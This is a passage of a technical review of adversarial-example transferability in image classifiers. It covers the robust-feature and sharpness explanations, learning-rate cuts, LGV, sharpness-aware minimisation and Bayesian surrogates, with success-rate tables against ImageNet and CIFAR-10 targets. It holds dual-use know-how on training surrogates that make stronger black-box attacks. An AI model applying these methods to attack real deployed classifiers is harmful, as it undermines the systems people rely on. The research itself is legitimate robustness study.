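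A more serious problem is using transferability to measure how similar two networks' representations are. Similarity is symmetric, but the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues showed that attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. Transfer also depends on which of the surrogate's features the attack exploits. A fully trained surrogate might keep every robust feature it learned, while an attack that follows the steepest gradient mostly changes the non-robust ones. In that case, lower transfer to the D_R target would not show that the surrogate had lost its robust features.

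Another cause might also weaken transfer to every target late in training and so hide a shift from robust to brittle features. Suppose this cause cuts success rates by a third, while the surrogate's growing reliance on brittle features raises transfer to the D_det target by a fifth. Transfer to that target would then fall by 20% (2/3 × 1.2 = 0.8), even though the features shifted as Benz and colleagues say. The test therefore can't rule out that networks learn robust features first, but it does show that this order is not enough to explain the late decline, because some other cause must reduce transfer to the targets that use brittle features by more than the shift raises it.

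Much of the older view still holds. Non-robust features exist and help with classification, and the experiment with conflicting patterns is good evidence that networks with batch normalisation can learn robust patterns before brittle ones. Surrogates that rely more on robust features also seem to transfer better. The weakest part of the view is the inference that early stopping improves transfer because robust features are learned first. The view also doesn't obviously explain why transfer should peak within a few epochs of a cut in the learning rate.

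### Are two kinds of feature enough?

A defender of the older view could say that brittleness comes in degrees. Zhang and colleagues blamed "very non-robust features" in the subtitle of their 2021 paper, which allows for moderately brittle patterns that many networks share and extremely brittle ones that few share. If networks learn the moderately brittle ones first, even a purely non-robust surrogate could peak early. This version fits Gubri and colleagues' curves better but is harder to test, because D_R and D_NR don't sort features by how brittle they are. Testing it would require several training sets, each made with networks that resist a different size of perturbation.

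Ilyas and colleagues admit a weakness in the basic definition. The sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, because the first part predicts the label and an attacker can flip the sum through the second. They answer that networks trained on D_rand and D_det could not have generalised if all non-robust features were of this sort. This shows that some non-robust features are useful in their own right, but not that every feature a network uses is purely robust or purely non-robust.

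*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes the account of Ilyas and colleagues as a view of vulnerability purely from the side of the data. The data alone can't explain why transfer differs between epoch 54 and epoch 150, because the training set is the same at both. An explanation also needs to cover how training selects among the patterns in the data, which the claim that robust features are learned first was meant to do.

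Some adversarial examples may not exploit useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for this possibility in 2019. They cited Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that don't transfer and found that a network can't learn a good classifier from them.

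Bugs would fit the results of Gubri and colleagues better than brittle features do. A bug is a blind spot peculiar to one network's weights, so it should be useless against any other network, whether that network relies on robust or non-robust features. If longer training gave the attack more bugs to exploit, transfer would fall against all four altered targets at once, as it did. A researcher could check this by making a new D_rand from the surrogate at each epoch and training a fresh network on it. If adversarial examples from later epochs consist increasingly of bugs, the networks trained on them should do progressively worse on ordinary test images.

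## The view that long training leaves the surrogate in a sharp region

Transfer peaks within a few epochs of a cut in the learning rate, and Gubri and colleagues based a rival explanation on that timing. In their account, a high learning rate keeps the weights bouncing between the walls of a valley in the loss landscape. When the rate drops, the weights sink towards the valley floor, and the surrogate's adversarial examples transfer best soon afterwards. Further training takes the weights into what Gubri and colleagues call a "deep hole", where the training loss is low but rises steeply if the weights move. The surrogate is then too specialised for its adversarial examples to transfer well.

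This account is about sharpness in weight space, but an attack changes the image, not the weights. The account therefore also has to explain why attacks on pixels should transfer worse when the surrogate's weights lie in a sharp region.

### Moving the learning-rate cut

The CIFAR-10 peak around epoch 54 could come from the learning-rate cut at epoch 50 or from the amount of training. To find out which, Gubri and colleagues trained ResNet-50 surrogates for 150 epochs, each with a single cut from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. They trained one more at a constant 0.1.

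When the learning rate was cut at epoch 50, 75, 100 or 125, the average success rate reached a similar peak just afterwards. The peak was smaller when the cut came at epoch 25, while the network was still in its initial phase of rapid learning. With a constant learning rate, transfer success rose and then levelled off without a peak. The same pattern held for each individual target.

These experiments, first posted in April 2023, are the strongest part of the case because the researchers changed the learning-rate schedule themselves and the peak in transferability moved with it. A surrogate that had trained for 125 epochs at the high rate could still reach its peak, and the decline began only after the rate was cut, so long training does no harm by itself. This rules out explanations that depend only on the number of epochs, including the simplest version of the robust-features view, in which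 a network relies more on brittle patterns the longer it trains.

The experiments don't rule out a modified version of that view. A high learning rate may prevent a network from learning fine, brittle patterns, because the noise in its weights keeps wiping them out. Cutting the rate would then allow the network to learn them, so transfer would peak just after the cut on this view too. The experiments show that the decline in transfer depends on the learning rate, but they don't show how a low rate makes the network a worse surrogate.

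### Sharpness over training

Gubri and colleagues tracked two measures of sharpness, the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the Hessian trace, through three training runs. Both fell abruptly at each learning-rate cut, just as transfer jumped. They then rose slowly while the training loss kept falling and transfer declined.

The correlation between sharpness and transfer is suggestive, but it rests on only two learning-rate cuts, because the sharpness measurements cover only the standard CIFAR-10 schedule. Each cut also changes several things at once. If it lowers sharpness and separately improves transfer, the two will move together even if neither affects the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a better test because it lowers sharpness directly during training, and it does improve transfer.

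For sharpness alone to rank the epochs as surrogates, a sharper network would always have to transfer worse. The obvious test is to compare the network just before the first learning-rate cut with the fully trained one. Gubri and colleagues report that sharpness drops and then slowly climbs, but they don't say whether it ends above or below its level before the first cut. Until someone makes that comparison, the CIFAR-10 results can't show whether sharpness ranks these two networks correctly.

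The ImageNet results show that ranking the surrogate's epochs by sharpness alone cannot predict which epoch transfers best to every target. With the same surrogate, transfer peaked after the first cut for some targets and after the second for others, yet the surrogate's sharpness at any given epoch is the same for every target.

Sharpness also fails to predict transfer at the start of training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps. Its sharpness, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss, was 6.3 at the start and peaked at 2,227.6. The network was far flatter before training, but it had learned nothing that an attacker could exploit. At best, then, sharpness can rank networks that have learned the task about equally well.

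### Do the training steps overshoot?

Gubri and colleagues also tested their idea that the weights bounce across a valley. They used the α-quantity from *Cockpit* (2021), a tool by Schneider, Dangel and Hennig for diagnosing training. For each training step, the tool estimates the loss and its slope at both ends of the step and fits a parabola through them, allowing for noise. The α-quantity is zero if the step ended at the bottom of the parabola, positive if it went past the bottom and negative if it stopped short.

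Take a single weight w with loss ½aw². A gradient step with learning rate η moves the weight from w to (1 − ηa)w. If −1 marks the start of the step and 0 marks the bottom, the step ends at

α = ηa − 1.

With a = 12 and η = 0.1, α is 0.2, so the step slightly overshoots the bottom. With η = 0.01, α is −0.88, so the step covers only 12% of the distance to the bottom.

Gubri and colleagues calculated α at every fourth step in the five epochs before the first cut and in the five epochs with the best transfer, which came straight after it. The mean was higher before the cut (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶). It was also higher before the second cut, but the p-value of 0.0044 was just under the threshold of 0.005 that they had set to allow for two tests. They concluded that training mostly crosses the valley before a cut and moves down into it afterwards.

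The toy example shows why this result is weak evidence for sharp holes. If the learning rate falls tenfold and the curvature stays the same, α falls automatically, so the test would probably have given the same result in a landscape without holes. The test also compares only the means. The mean α fell after the cut, but the average step before the cut may not have overshot at all. The plot of these values in the doctoral thesis *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples* (Gubri, 2023) has an axis labelled from −0.75 to 0.25, which suggests that many steps stopped short.

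The tiny p-value is weak evidence that the difference is large. Five epochs of about 390 steps give nearly 490 measurements for each group, enough to detect a small effect. The t-test also assumes that the measurements are independent, but consecutive steps of one training run start from almost the same weights.

### Why a lower learning rate allows sharper weights

In the toy example, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηa. If a is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the weight jumps across the valley at each step, landing farther from the bottom each time. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a curvature of 20. At a learning rate of 0.09 the factor is −0.8 and the weight settles, while at 0.11 it is −1.2 and the weight diverges. A high learning rate therefore keeps gradient descent from settling in a very sharp valley.

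Cohen and colleagues found similar but stranger behavior in real networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training image at each step and so has no sampling noise. The largest Hessian eigenvalue tended to rise until it reached about 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. The weights began to oscillate, and the loss fluctuated over short periods but still fell over long ones. They call this regime the edge of stability.

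In one run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after the network had reached this regime. This raised the limit on sharpness from 200 to 300, and sharpness immediately started to increase towards it. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behaviour and proves why its final sharpness is close to 2/η. Theorists are still working on the phenomenon, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

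Gubri and colleagues trained with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Cohen and colleagues show that the usual form of momentum changes the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the momentum setting. Gubri and colleagues used β = 0.9, so the limit would be 38 at the initial learning rate, 380 after the first cut and 3,800 after the second, allowing much sharper weights after each cut.

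This offers a plausible mechanism for the slow climb in sharpness, but it makes the sudden drop puzzling. Sharpness rises as soon as the learning rate falls in full-batch training, whereas in the surrogates it fell before it rose.

The difference probably comes from the small random batches in ordinary training. Cohen and colleagues point out that sharpness doesn't settle at any particular value under stochastic gradient descent, although larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. We therefore can't predict a surrogate's sharpness from the limit of 2/η. In the long run, a lower learning rate still tends to go with sharper weights, which fits the climb, but the drop needs another explanation.

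### What else changes at the cut

One candidate is gradient noise. Suppose each gradient in the toy example has a random error with variance σ². The weight never comes to rest at the bottom and instead jitters around it. When ηa is small,

variance of w ≈ ησ²/(2a), and average extra loss ≈ ησ²/4.

Cutting the learning rate η tenfold reduces both the variance of the weights around the bottom of the valley and the resulting excess loss by a factor of ten. The typical distance from the bottom falls by a factor of about 3.2. The training loss can therefore fall quickly even if the network learns no new patterns. An attacker who saves the weights after some epoch gets one random point from their jitter around the bottom. Less jitter might make that saved copy a better surrogate even if the valley's curvature has not changed.

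The network's confidence also changes. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the network gives to the correct label. With two classes, the curvature of this loss with respect to the difference between the two class scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at p = 0.8 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, about 16 times lower. If the training loss falls at the cut because the network becomes more confident on its training images, Hessian sharpness can fall for that reason alone.

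Cohen and colleagues found that late in full-batch training, the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell as the network grew more confident, although a separate measure of how strongly its outputs respond to changes in its weights kept rising. This kind of flattening does not necessarily help an attacker, because with two classes, higher confidence shrinks the input gradient without changing its direction, and the basic iterative method uses only the signs of the gradient's components.

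The rise in transfer and the later decline may therefore have different causes. Reduced jitter could explain much of the sudden rise, and sharpening could plausibly explain the slow decline. Gubri and colleagues did not separate these two effects. One way to separate them would be to train at a high, constant learning rate and average the weights of many saved copies, which removes most of the jitter without lowering the rate. An earlier study had come close to doing this.

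### LGV

Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) introduced this attack in *LGV*. The name stands for "large geometric vicinity". They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 130 epochs and trained it for ten more at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half the original starting rate. This rate is high enough to push the weights out of the valley where they had settled. They saved the weights four times per epoch, which gave 40 copies.

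Each step of the attack uses the input gradient of one copy. The attacker shuffles the 40 copies and cycles through them, so fifty attack steps need the same computation as fifty steps on a single network. Gubri and colleagues also averaged the 40 sets of weights to make one network, which they call LGV-SWA.

They tested the surrogates on 2,000 images against eight convolutional networks at a budget of 4/255. The table lists weight-space sharpness and success rates in per cent, with the unweighted mean over the eight targets in the last column.

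| Surrogate | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | Inception v3 | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 558 | 16,258 | 45.3 | 16.6 | 5.3 | 23.1 |
| Original network with random noise in the weights | | | 60.6 | 22.7 | 6.6 | 31.4 |
| LGV-SWA (average of 40 copies) | 30 | 1,837 | 84.9 | 42.4 | 12.2 | 50.3 |
| LGV (40 copies in turn) | 168 per copy | 4,295 per copy | 95.4 | 67.8 | 25.3 | 70.9 |

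The averaged network, LGV-SWA, was much flatter than the original, and its adversarial examples fooled the targets more than twice as often. It was also flatter over a finite distance. Moving the weights by 100 in a random direction raised its loss by 0.40, compared with 6.67 for the original. Its natural accuracy was lower, at 72.2% against 76.1%, so its better transfer didn't come from being a better classifier.

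The second row shows that the exact weights matter. At each attack step, Gubri and colleagues added a little random noise to every weight of the original network, and transfer improved against all eight targets, though only for a narrow range of noise sizes. Adding noise to the input gradients instead didn't help at any size they tried. An attack on one fixed set of weights apparently exploits details that small changes to the weights destroy, as we would expect if the original network is too specialised.

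The individual copies were flatter than the original network on both Hessian measures, and their loss rose by only 1.12 on average when their weights moved the same distance of 100. But Gubri and colleagues report that a single copy is a *worse* surrogate than the original, so ranking these networks by sharpness alone gives the wrong order. They acknowledge that other factors must be involved.

Jitter may also affect transfer. A single LGV copy resembles an ordinary surrogate from just before a learning-rate cut, since both come from training at a high rate and sit at a random point in a wide valley. Averaging the copies moves the weights towards the middle. A good surrogate may need to be both in a wide valley and near its middle. An early-stopped network could meet both conditions for a few epochs, after the cut has reduced the jitter and before the weights have reached a much sharper region.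 This explanation fits the results on both datasets, but neither study tested it.

Flatness also doesn't explain why using all 40 copies in turn works so much better than using their average. Adding random noise to the averaged network raised its mean success rate only from 50.3% to 55.8%, while the actual copies reached 70.9%. The directions in which the copies differ must therefore be useful in themselves. Some of that usefulness carries over between networks. Gubri and colleagues ran LGV on a second, independently trained network, took the differences between its copies and their average, and added them to the first averaged network. The success rate was 8.6 points higher than with random noise, but 7.5 points lower than with the first network's own copies.

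They then added the same differences to the weights of an ordinary network that LGV had not flattened. At full size, the differences moved the weights out of the region of low loss, and the success rate was 32.8 points lower than at half size. At half size, the success rate was 10 points higher than with random noise. The width of the low-loss region therefore limits how far an attacker can vary the weights. This is a second way flatness could help an attack that uses many copies.

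### Why flat weights might help an attack on pixels

Gubri and colleagues explain the benefit with their surrogate–target misalignment hypothesis. The attacker looks for an image where the surrogate's loss is high but needs the target's loss to be high there too. Suppose the target's loss, as a function of the image, has the same shape as the surrogate's but is shifted slightly. An adversarial example at a peak of the surrogate's loss is then slightly off the matching peak of the target's. The target's loss is still high there if the peak is wide, but much lower if it is narrow. The idea comes from an older explanation of generalisation, in which the training and test losses are shifted relative to each other in weight space.

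A simple case makes the difference clear. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 4 at the adversarial example, and the target has the same peak displaced by a distance d. If c is the downward curvature of the peak, the target's loss is about

4 − ½cd².

With d = 0.2, the loss on the target is 3.8 for a peak of curvature 10 and only 1.0 for a peak of curvature 150. Under cross-entropy, the target then gives the correct label a probability of about 2% in the first case and 37% in the second. With ten classes, the target certainly misclassifies the first image, because some other label must be more probable, but it may well classify the second correctly. The two examples have the same loss on the surrogate, so an attacker who looks only at that loss can't tell which one will transfer.

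The displacement matters as much as the curvature. At d = 0.05, the two losses are 3.99 and 3.81, so the wide peak has almost no advantage.

The curvature in this example is in the input landscape, while the Hessian figures describe the weights, so Gubri and colleagues examined the input landscape directly. For each of 500 images, they took the plane containing the original image, an adversarial example made with LGV and one made on the original network, then averaged the loss across these planes. The combined loss of the LGV copies was much smoother than the original network's, and the LGV examples lay in a wide region of high loss. The original network had sharper peaks, which attracted the attack more strongly. The loss contours of a separate ResNet-50 target resembled LGV's but were shifted.

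They also moved the weights in a straight line from the original network to LGV-SWA, and the targets' loss on the resulting adversarial examples rose along the way. This supports a link between the averaged network and transfer, although much else about the network also changes along that line.

The maps are suggestive, but an average over 500 images can look smooth even when the individual surfaces are rough, and it can show a clear shift that few of them share. Each plane also covers only two of the roughly 150,000 dimensions (224 × 224 × 3) of a standard ImageNet input, and those two directions were chosen because the attacks had moved along them. Gubri and colleagues do not report similar maps for the early-stopping experiments, so we don't know whether adversarial examples become flatter in input space at the epochs when transfer peaks.

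Flatness can't be the only aim. Gubri and colleagues note that a completely flat loss would give the attack no gradient to follow.

### Is another architecture a displacement?

The hypothesis assumes that, near an adversarial example x, the target's loss at x is roughly the surrogate's loss at x − s for some small displacement s. Gubri and colleagues consider this most reasonable when the two networks share an architecture or belong to the same family. Even then it is a strong assumption, because two training runs end with different weights, and that difference can lower, reshape or remove a peak in the loss as well as shift it.

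If the target has a different architecture from the surrogate, its loss may have no matching peak. Suppose the surrogate's loss is close to 4 throughout a wide region, but the target's loss is 0.1 everywhere in it. The adversarial example then fails on the target, however flat the surrogate's loss is around it. An adversarial bug would fail in this way. A wider peak improves transfer only if the two networks share the weakness.

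The hypothesis is also hard to test without a measurement of the displacement. The LGV study shows the displacement in a contour plot but doesn't give a distance that would predict which targets benefit most. The success rates don't settle this either, because ResNet-50, the target most closely related to the surrogate, has the largest gain in percentage points but the smallest proportional gain. Compared with the original network, LGV-SWA gained 39.6 points against ResNet-50, 25.8 against VGG19 and 6.9 against Inception v3, while the success rates grew by factors of 1.9, 2.6 and 2.3 respectively.

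In another experiment in the study, the results did differ by target architecture. Gubri and colleagues split the variation among the 40 copies into independent directions and rebuilt the attack with more and more of them. For ResNet-50 and similar targets, a direction's contribution to the success rate was roughly proportional to how much the copies varied along it. For Inception v3, all directions contributed about equally. DenseNet-201 and VGG19 fell in between. The shape of the surrogate's valley seems to be quite informative about closely related architectures but much less so about others.

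Vision transformers are an even harder case for the hypothesis. In their later study, Gubri and colleagues tested an LGV-SWA surrogate on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. It raised the success rate against ResNet-50 from 44.5% to 82.5%, but only from 1.8% to 3.1% against ViT-B and from 3.3% to 5.7% against Swin-S. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that the displacement between a convolutional network and a transformer is too large for this much flattening to overcome, but then the peaks on the two surfaces may be largely unrelated, and calling the difference a displacement no longer explains much.

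## What happens when surrogates are trained to be flat

Deliberately flattening the surrogate and checking whether its adversarial examples transfer better is a stronger test than the timing of the learning-rate cuts. Gubri and colleagues did this with seven training methods that other researchers had developed to improve accuracy on ordinary images by finding weights around which the loss is flatter. Every method produced a better surrogate than ordinary training, and the six based on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also beat early stopping. All seven act on the loss in weight space, not in input space.

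### Averaging the weights

The simplest of the seven is stochastic weight averaging (SWA). A researcher saves n copies of a network late in an ordinary training run and averages each weight across them:

w_SWA = (w⁽¹⁾ + w⁽²⁾ + … + w⁽ⁿ⁾) ÷ n.

Averaging the copies' weights produces a single network. Batch normalisation relies on stored averages of a network's activations, and the copies' stored averages don't fit the new weights, so they must be recomputed before the network is used. Gubri and colleagues did this by passing training images through the averaged network.

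Averaging moves the weights towards the middle of the valley. If one copy is at 0.3 and another at −0.2, with the bottom at 0, their average is 0.05. In a parabolic valley, this would lower the loss without changing the sharpness, because the curvature is the same everywhere. Averaging can reach flatter weights only where the curvature varies.

At a budget of 4/255, SWA raised the average success rate on CIFAR-10 from 56.6% to 60.5%, well short of the 67.7% from early stopping. With a ResNet-18 surrogate on ImageNet, it raised the rate from 13.3% to 15.2%, slightly above early stopping's 14.5%.

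These gains may be small because the averaged copies of the weights were too similar. Gubri and colleagues took them from the last quarter of training, when the learning rate had already fallen to 0.001 and the weights were moving very little. LGV-SWA averages copies collected at a much higher learning rate. With ResNet-50 surrogates and the same ten ImageNet targets, its success rates average 38.7%, compared with 20.8% for SWA. Averaging seems to help much more when the weights have first moved around a wide region, although LGV-SWA also had ten extra epochs of training.

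### One step of SAM

SAM changes the training itself, replacing the loss at the current weights w with the highest loss nearby:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + e) over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ.

Finding the true maximum at every training step would take far too long, so SAM approximates the loss near w by its slope. If g is the gradient at w, a small shift e changes the loss by about e · g, and the best shift of length ρ points straight along g. Each step therefore has two parts:

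1. Compute g = ∇L(w) and the uphill shift e = ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights w + e, return to w, and take the ordinary downhill step with this new gradient: w ← w − η(∇L(w + e) + λw).

The term λw is weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero and was also used to train the ordinary surrogates. SAM computes two gradients per step instead of one, so training takes about twice as much compute.

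The loss L = ½(w₁² + 50w₂²) has one shallow direction and one steep one. At the point (1, 0.1), its gradient is (w₁, 50w₂) = (1, 5), with length √26, or about 5.1. With ρ = 0.05, the uphill shift is about (0.01, 0.049), which moves the weights to (1.01, 0.149), where the gradient is about (1.01, 7.45). With ρ = 0.3, the shifted weights are (1.06, 0.394) and the gradient is about (1.06, 19.7).

SAM has hardly changed the gradient in the shallow direction, but it has multiplied the steep one by 1.5 at the smaller ρ and by almost 4 at the larger. In general, for a bowl like this, SAM multiplies each component of the gradient by

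1 + ρa/‖g‖,

where a is the curvature in that direction. A larger ρ therefore gives more weight to the sharp directions.

The same formula suggests why SAM would avoid sharp valleys. As the weights approach the bottom, ‖g‖ shrinks but the uphill shift keeps its full length ρ, so the steps don't fade away as they do in ordinary gradient descent. For a single weight with loss ½aw² and learning rate η, the weight ends up jumping back and forth between two points at a distance of

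ηaρ/(2 − ηa)

from the bottom. With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, this distance is 0.1 in a valley of curvature 50 and only 0.003 in one of curvature 2. The loss at those points is 0.25 in the sharp valley and about 0.00001 in the flat one. Training can thus reach a low loss in the flat valley but not in the sharp one, at least until the learning rate falls.

Gubri and colleagues also tested five variants:

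- ASAM scales the neighbourhood to the size of each weight, which deals with the rescaling problem that affects raw sharpness. Its inventors recommend a ρ ten times larger than SAM's.
- GSAM splits the gradient from the uphill stage into two parts and uses only the orthogonal one in the downhill stage.
- AGSAM combines ASAM and GSAM.
- WASAM averages the weights of a network trained with SAM.
- LookSAM computes the extra gradient only at every fifth step, which cuts the additional cost to about a fifth.

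### Success rates

With the original neighbourhood size of ρ = 0.05, adversarial examples from the SAM surrogate fooled the average CIFAR-10 target 77.3% of the time. That is about 21 points better than full ordinary training and 10 points better than early stopping. On ImageNet, the ResNet-18 trained with SAM reached 18.7%, a gain of 5.4 points over full training, compared with 1.2 points for early stopping.

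Foret and colleagues chose ρ = 0.05 for accuracy on ordinary images, but that value might not be best for transfer. Gubri and colleagues therefore tuned ρ for transfer on CIFAR-10, again with stand-in networks as targets. The best value was larger than the original for every variant, though LookSAM gained very little from the change. They call SAM with the larger value "l-SAM", for large-neighbourhood SAM.

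Their paper gives this ρ as 0.3 in the main text but 0.4 in the appendix. Both are many times the original value. Other researchers had already tried values up to 0.3 when tuning for accuracy, but 0.4 would be outside that range. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the published code to see which value was used.

The table compares the main ways of training a ResNet-50 surrogate, using attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Success rates are percentages averaged over ten targets. Training compute is the number of gradient computations relative to full ordinary training. Slight adversarial training means training on adversarial examples with a very small perturbation budget.

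| Training method | ImageNet success | CIFAR-10 success | ImageNet cost | CIFAR-10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 17.81 | 56.06 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 19.97 | 70.16 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| SWA | 20.83 | 60.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.74 | 62.45 | 4 | 8 |
| Large-neighbourhood SAM | 48.75 | 85.50 | 2 | 2 |
| Large-neighbourhood AGSAM | 53.14 | 85.72 | 2 | 2 |
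| Large-neighbourhood LookSAM | 34.92 | 77.49 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

On ImageNet, early stopping adds only about 2 points, while large-neighbourhood SAM adds 31. An attacker who can train for twice as long therefore has little reason to stop an ordinary run early. Even LookSAM, which adds less than 25% to the training time, does much better than early stopping on ImageNet.

Early stopping gives about half of SAM's gain on CIFAR-10 but only 7% of it on ImageNet. If both methods work by keeping the weights out of sharp regions, early stopping must do this far less well on ImageNet. That may be true, but the study has no ImageNet sharpness curves to test it. Gubri and colleagues also reused on ImageNet the ρ they had tuned on CIFAR-10, so SAM might gain even more with a ρ tuned for ImageNet.

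### Targets that SAM barely reaches

On ImageNet, large-neighbourhood SAM and slight adversarial training have almost the same average success rates, 48.75% and 49.74%, but the two surrogates work well against different targets. The next table gives success rates in per cent at 4/255, all from ResNet-50 surrogates.

| ImageNet target | Ordinary training | LGV-SWA | Large-neighbourhood SAM | Slight adversarial training |
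|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.5 | 82.5 | 85.7 | 76.3 |
| VGG19 | 16.2 | 40.9 | 58.2 | 48.1 |
| DenseNet-201 | 16.4 | 42.4 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| Inception v3 | 8.0 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 40.8 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 17.4 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 3.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 |

SAM does better against VGG19 and all four targets from the ResNet family. Slight adversarial training does better against the other five, and its advantage is largest where transfer is hardest. Against ViT-B, 174 of its 1,000 images fool the target, compared with 40 for SAM. The gap remains at a larger perturbation budget of 8/255, where the rates are 38.5% and 9.1% respectively.

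Like LGV-SWA, large-neighbourhood SAM therefore works very well on models closely related to the surrogate but poorly on transformers. Slight adversarial training must have some further effect that carries over to other architectures.

On CIFAR-10, large-neighbourhood SAM beats slight adversarial training against all nine targets in the breakdown, at all three budgets. But none of those targets is a transformer, and transformers are where SAM does worst on ImageNet. The ImageNet comparison isn't perfectly controlled either, because Gubri and colleagues downloaded the adversarially trained network from an earlier study by Springer and colleagues instead of training it with their own recipe. Differences in training recipe are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap against ViT-B, but they could matter where the two methods are close.

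### Combining SAM with other attacks

Most methods for improving transfer change the attack rather than the surrogate's training. Gubri and colleagues combined nine of these methods with large-neighbourhood SAM on ImageNet. The table gives average percentage success rates over the ten targets at 4/255, with the plain basic iterative method in the top row.

| Technique added to the attack | Ordinary surrogate | SAM surrogate |
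|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| Ghost networks: random dropout or changes to skip connections | 27.8 | 52.8 |
| Favouring gradients that pass through skip connections | 29.3 | 51.5 |
| LGV: many copies from extra training at a high learning rate | 53.5 | 54.7 |
| Random resizing of the image | 47.0 | 72.5 |
| Rescaled copies of the image | 26.9 | 56.7 |
| Smoothing the gradient around the image | 24.9 | 59.4 |
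| Momentum | 26.8 | 59.6 |
| Nesterov momentum | 22.3 | 46.5 |
| Reverse adversarial perturbation | 26.2 | 56.2 |

The SAM surrogate gives a higher average success rate than the ordinary one with all nine techniques, by 0.4 to 35.5 points across the three budgets. SAM with random resizing is the strongest combination by a wide margin, but it still fools ViT-B only 14.2% of the time at this budget, less often than a slightly adversarially trained surrogate does with the plain attack.

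The three techniques that alter the surrogate during the attack (ghost networks, skip-connection gradients and LGV) add 10 to 36 points to the ordinary surrogate but only 3 to 6 to the SAM surrogate. Those that alter the image add nearly as much to the SAM surrogate as to the ordinary one, and sometimes more. Varying a surrogate's weights and flattening them during training therefore seem to have overlapping effects, as they should if both stop the attack from exploiting details specific to one set of weights.

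Reverse adversarial perturbation, which searches for flatness in input space, adds 8.4 points to the ordinary surrogate and 7.5 to the SAM surrogate. Gubri and colleagues infer that flat weights and flat adversarial examples help in different ways. If SAM had already made the adversarial examples flat, this attack should have helped the SAM surrogate less than it did. Nesterov momentum is an exception, since at 4/255 the SAM surrogate does slightly worse with it than with the plain attack.

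The only other exceptions involve LGV. Its average success rate barely rises with SAM, and against some targets LGV does worse with SAM than on an ordinary network. At 4/255, its success rate falls from 93.3% to 88.7% against ResNet-50, from 78.1% to 74.3% against ResNet-152, and from 5.0% to 4.5% against ViT-B. It also falls against four targets at 2/255 and three at 8/255.

A likely reason is that LGV's extra training uses ordinary gradient steps, which may move the weights away from the region that SAM found. Gubri and colleagues suggest this explanation and propose adapting LGV to SAM. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) similarly found that attacking many copies from the neighbourhood of one very good surrogate could reduce transfer.

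### Surrogates with random weights

In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) arrived at a method very close to SAM by treating the surrogate's weights as uncertain. They described the weights by a probability distribution around a central set ŵ. The simplest version adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. At every attack step, the attacker draws fresh weights from the distribution and follows the average input gradient.

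This works only if the network still classifies well after the noise, so they fine-tuned the central weights for ten epochs to lower the worst loss nearby. The worst shift under a slope approximation is again along the gradient, Δw = λg/‖g‖, and training follows

g + HΔw,

where H is the Hessian. SAM's gradient at w + e is also about g + He, so the two methods agree to first order, with λ in place of ρ. The researchers estimated HΔw by comparing gradients at two points only 0.1 apart and then scaling up the difference. For CIFAR-10 they set λ to 2 in the Gaussian version, which is much larger than the ρ of large-neighbourhood SAM. Distances in weight space aren't strictly comparable between architectures, but both groups ended up with unusually strong flattening.

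Their experiment separates the effect of random weights from the effect of the fine-tuning. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the budget was 4/255, and the averages cover six targets with other architectures:

| Surrogate | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 43.06 |
| Random weights, no fine-tuning | 57.36 |
| Random weights, flat fine-tuning | 78.98 |
| Random weights, flat fine-tuning, distribution estimated from training copies | 83.38 |

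Random weights alone added 14 points, much as weight noise had helped in the LGV study. Flat fine-tuning added another 22. The last row replaces the simple Gaussian with SWAG, which estimates the distribution's centre and spread from copies of the weights saved during training.

The paper also includes a small direct check of flatness. Before fine-tuning, the central network classified 91.68% of test images correctly, and the worst of 100 networks drawn around it classified 90.59% correctly. After fine-tuning, the figures were 92.65% and 91.91%. The gap between the two shrank from 1.09 points to 0.74, so accuracy became a little less sensitive to changes in the weights. The network also became more accurate, and fine-tuning may have changed other things that matter to an attacker.

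On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 8/255, the full method averaged a 91.33% success rate over ten convolutional targets, compared with 72.28% for LGV and 27.69% for the basic iterative method. Against Inception v3, the full method's hardest target, the rates were 73.12%, 45.76% and 15.60%. Much of the advantage must come from using many networks instead of one, so these figures can't be compared with those of a single SAM surrogate. A later paper, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), also varies the input, so that the attacker in effect uses many surrogates and many versions of the image.

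### Changing the weights during the attack

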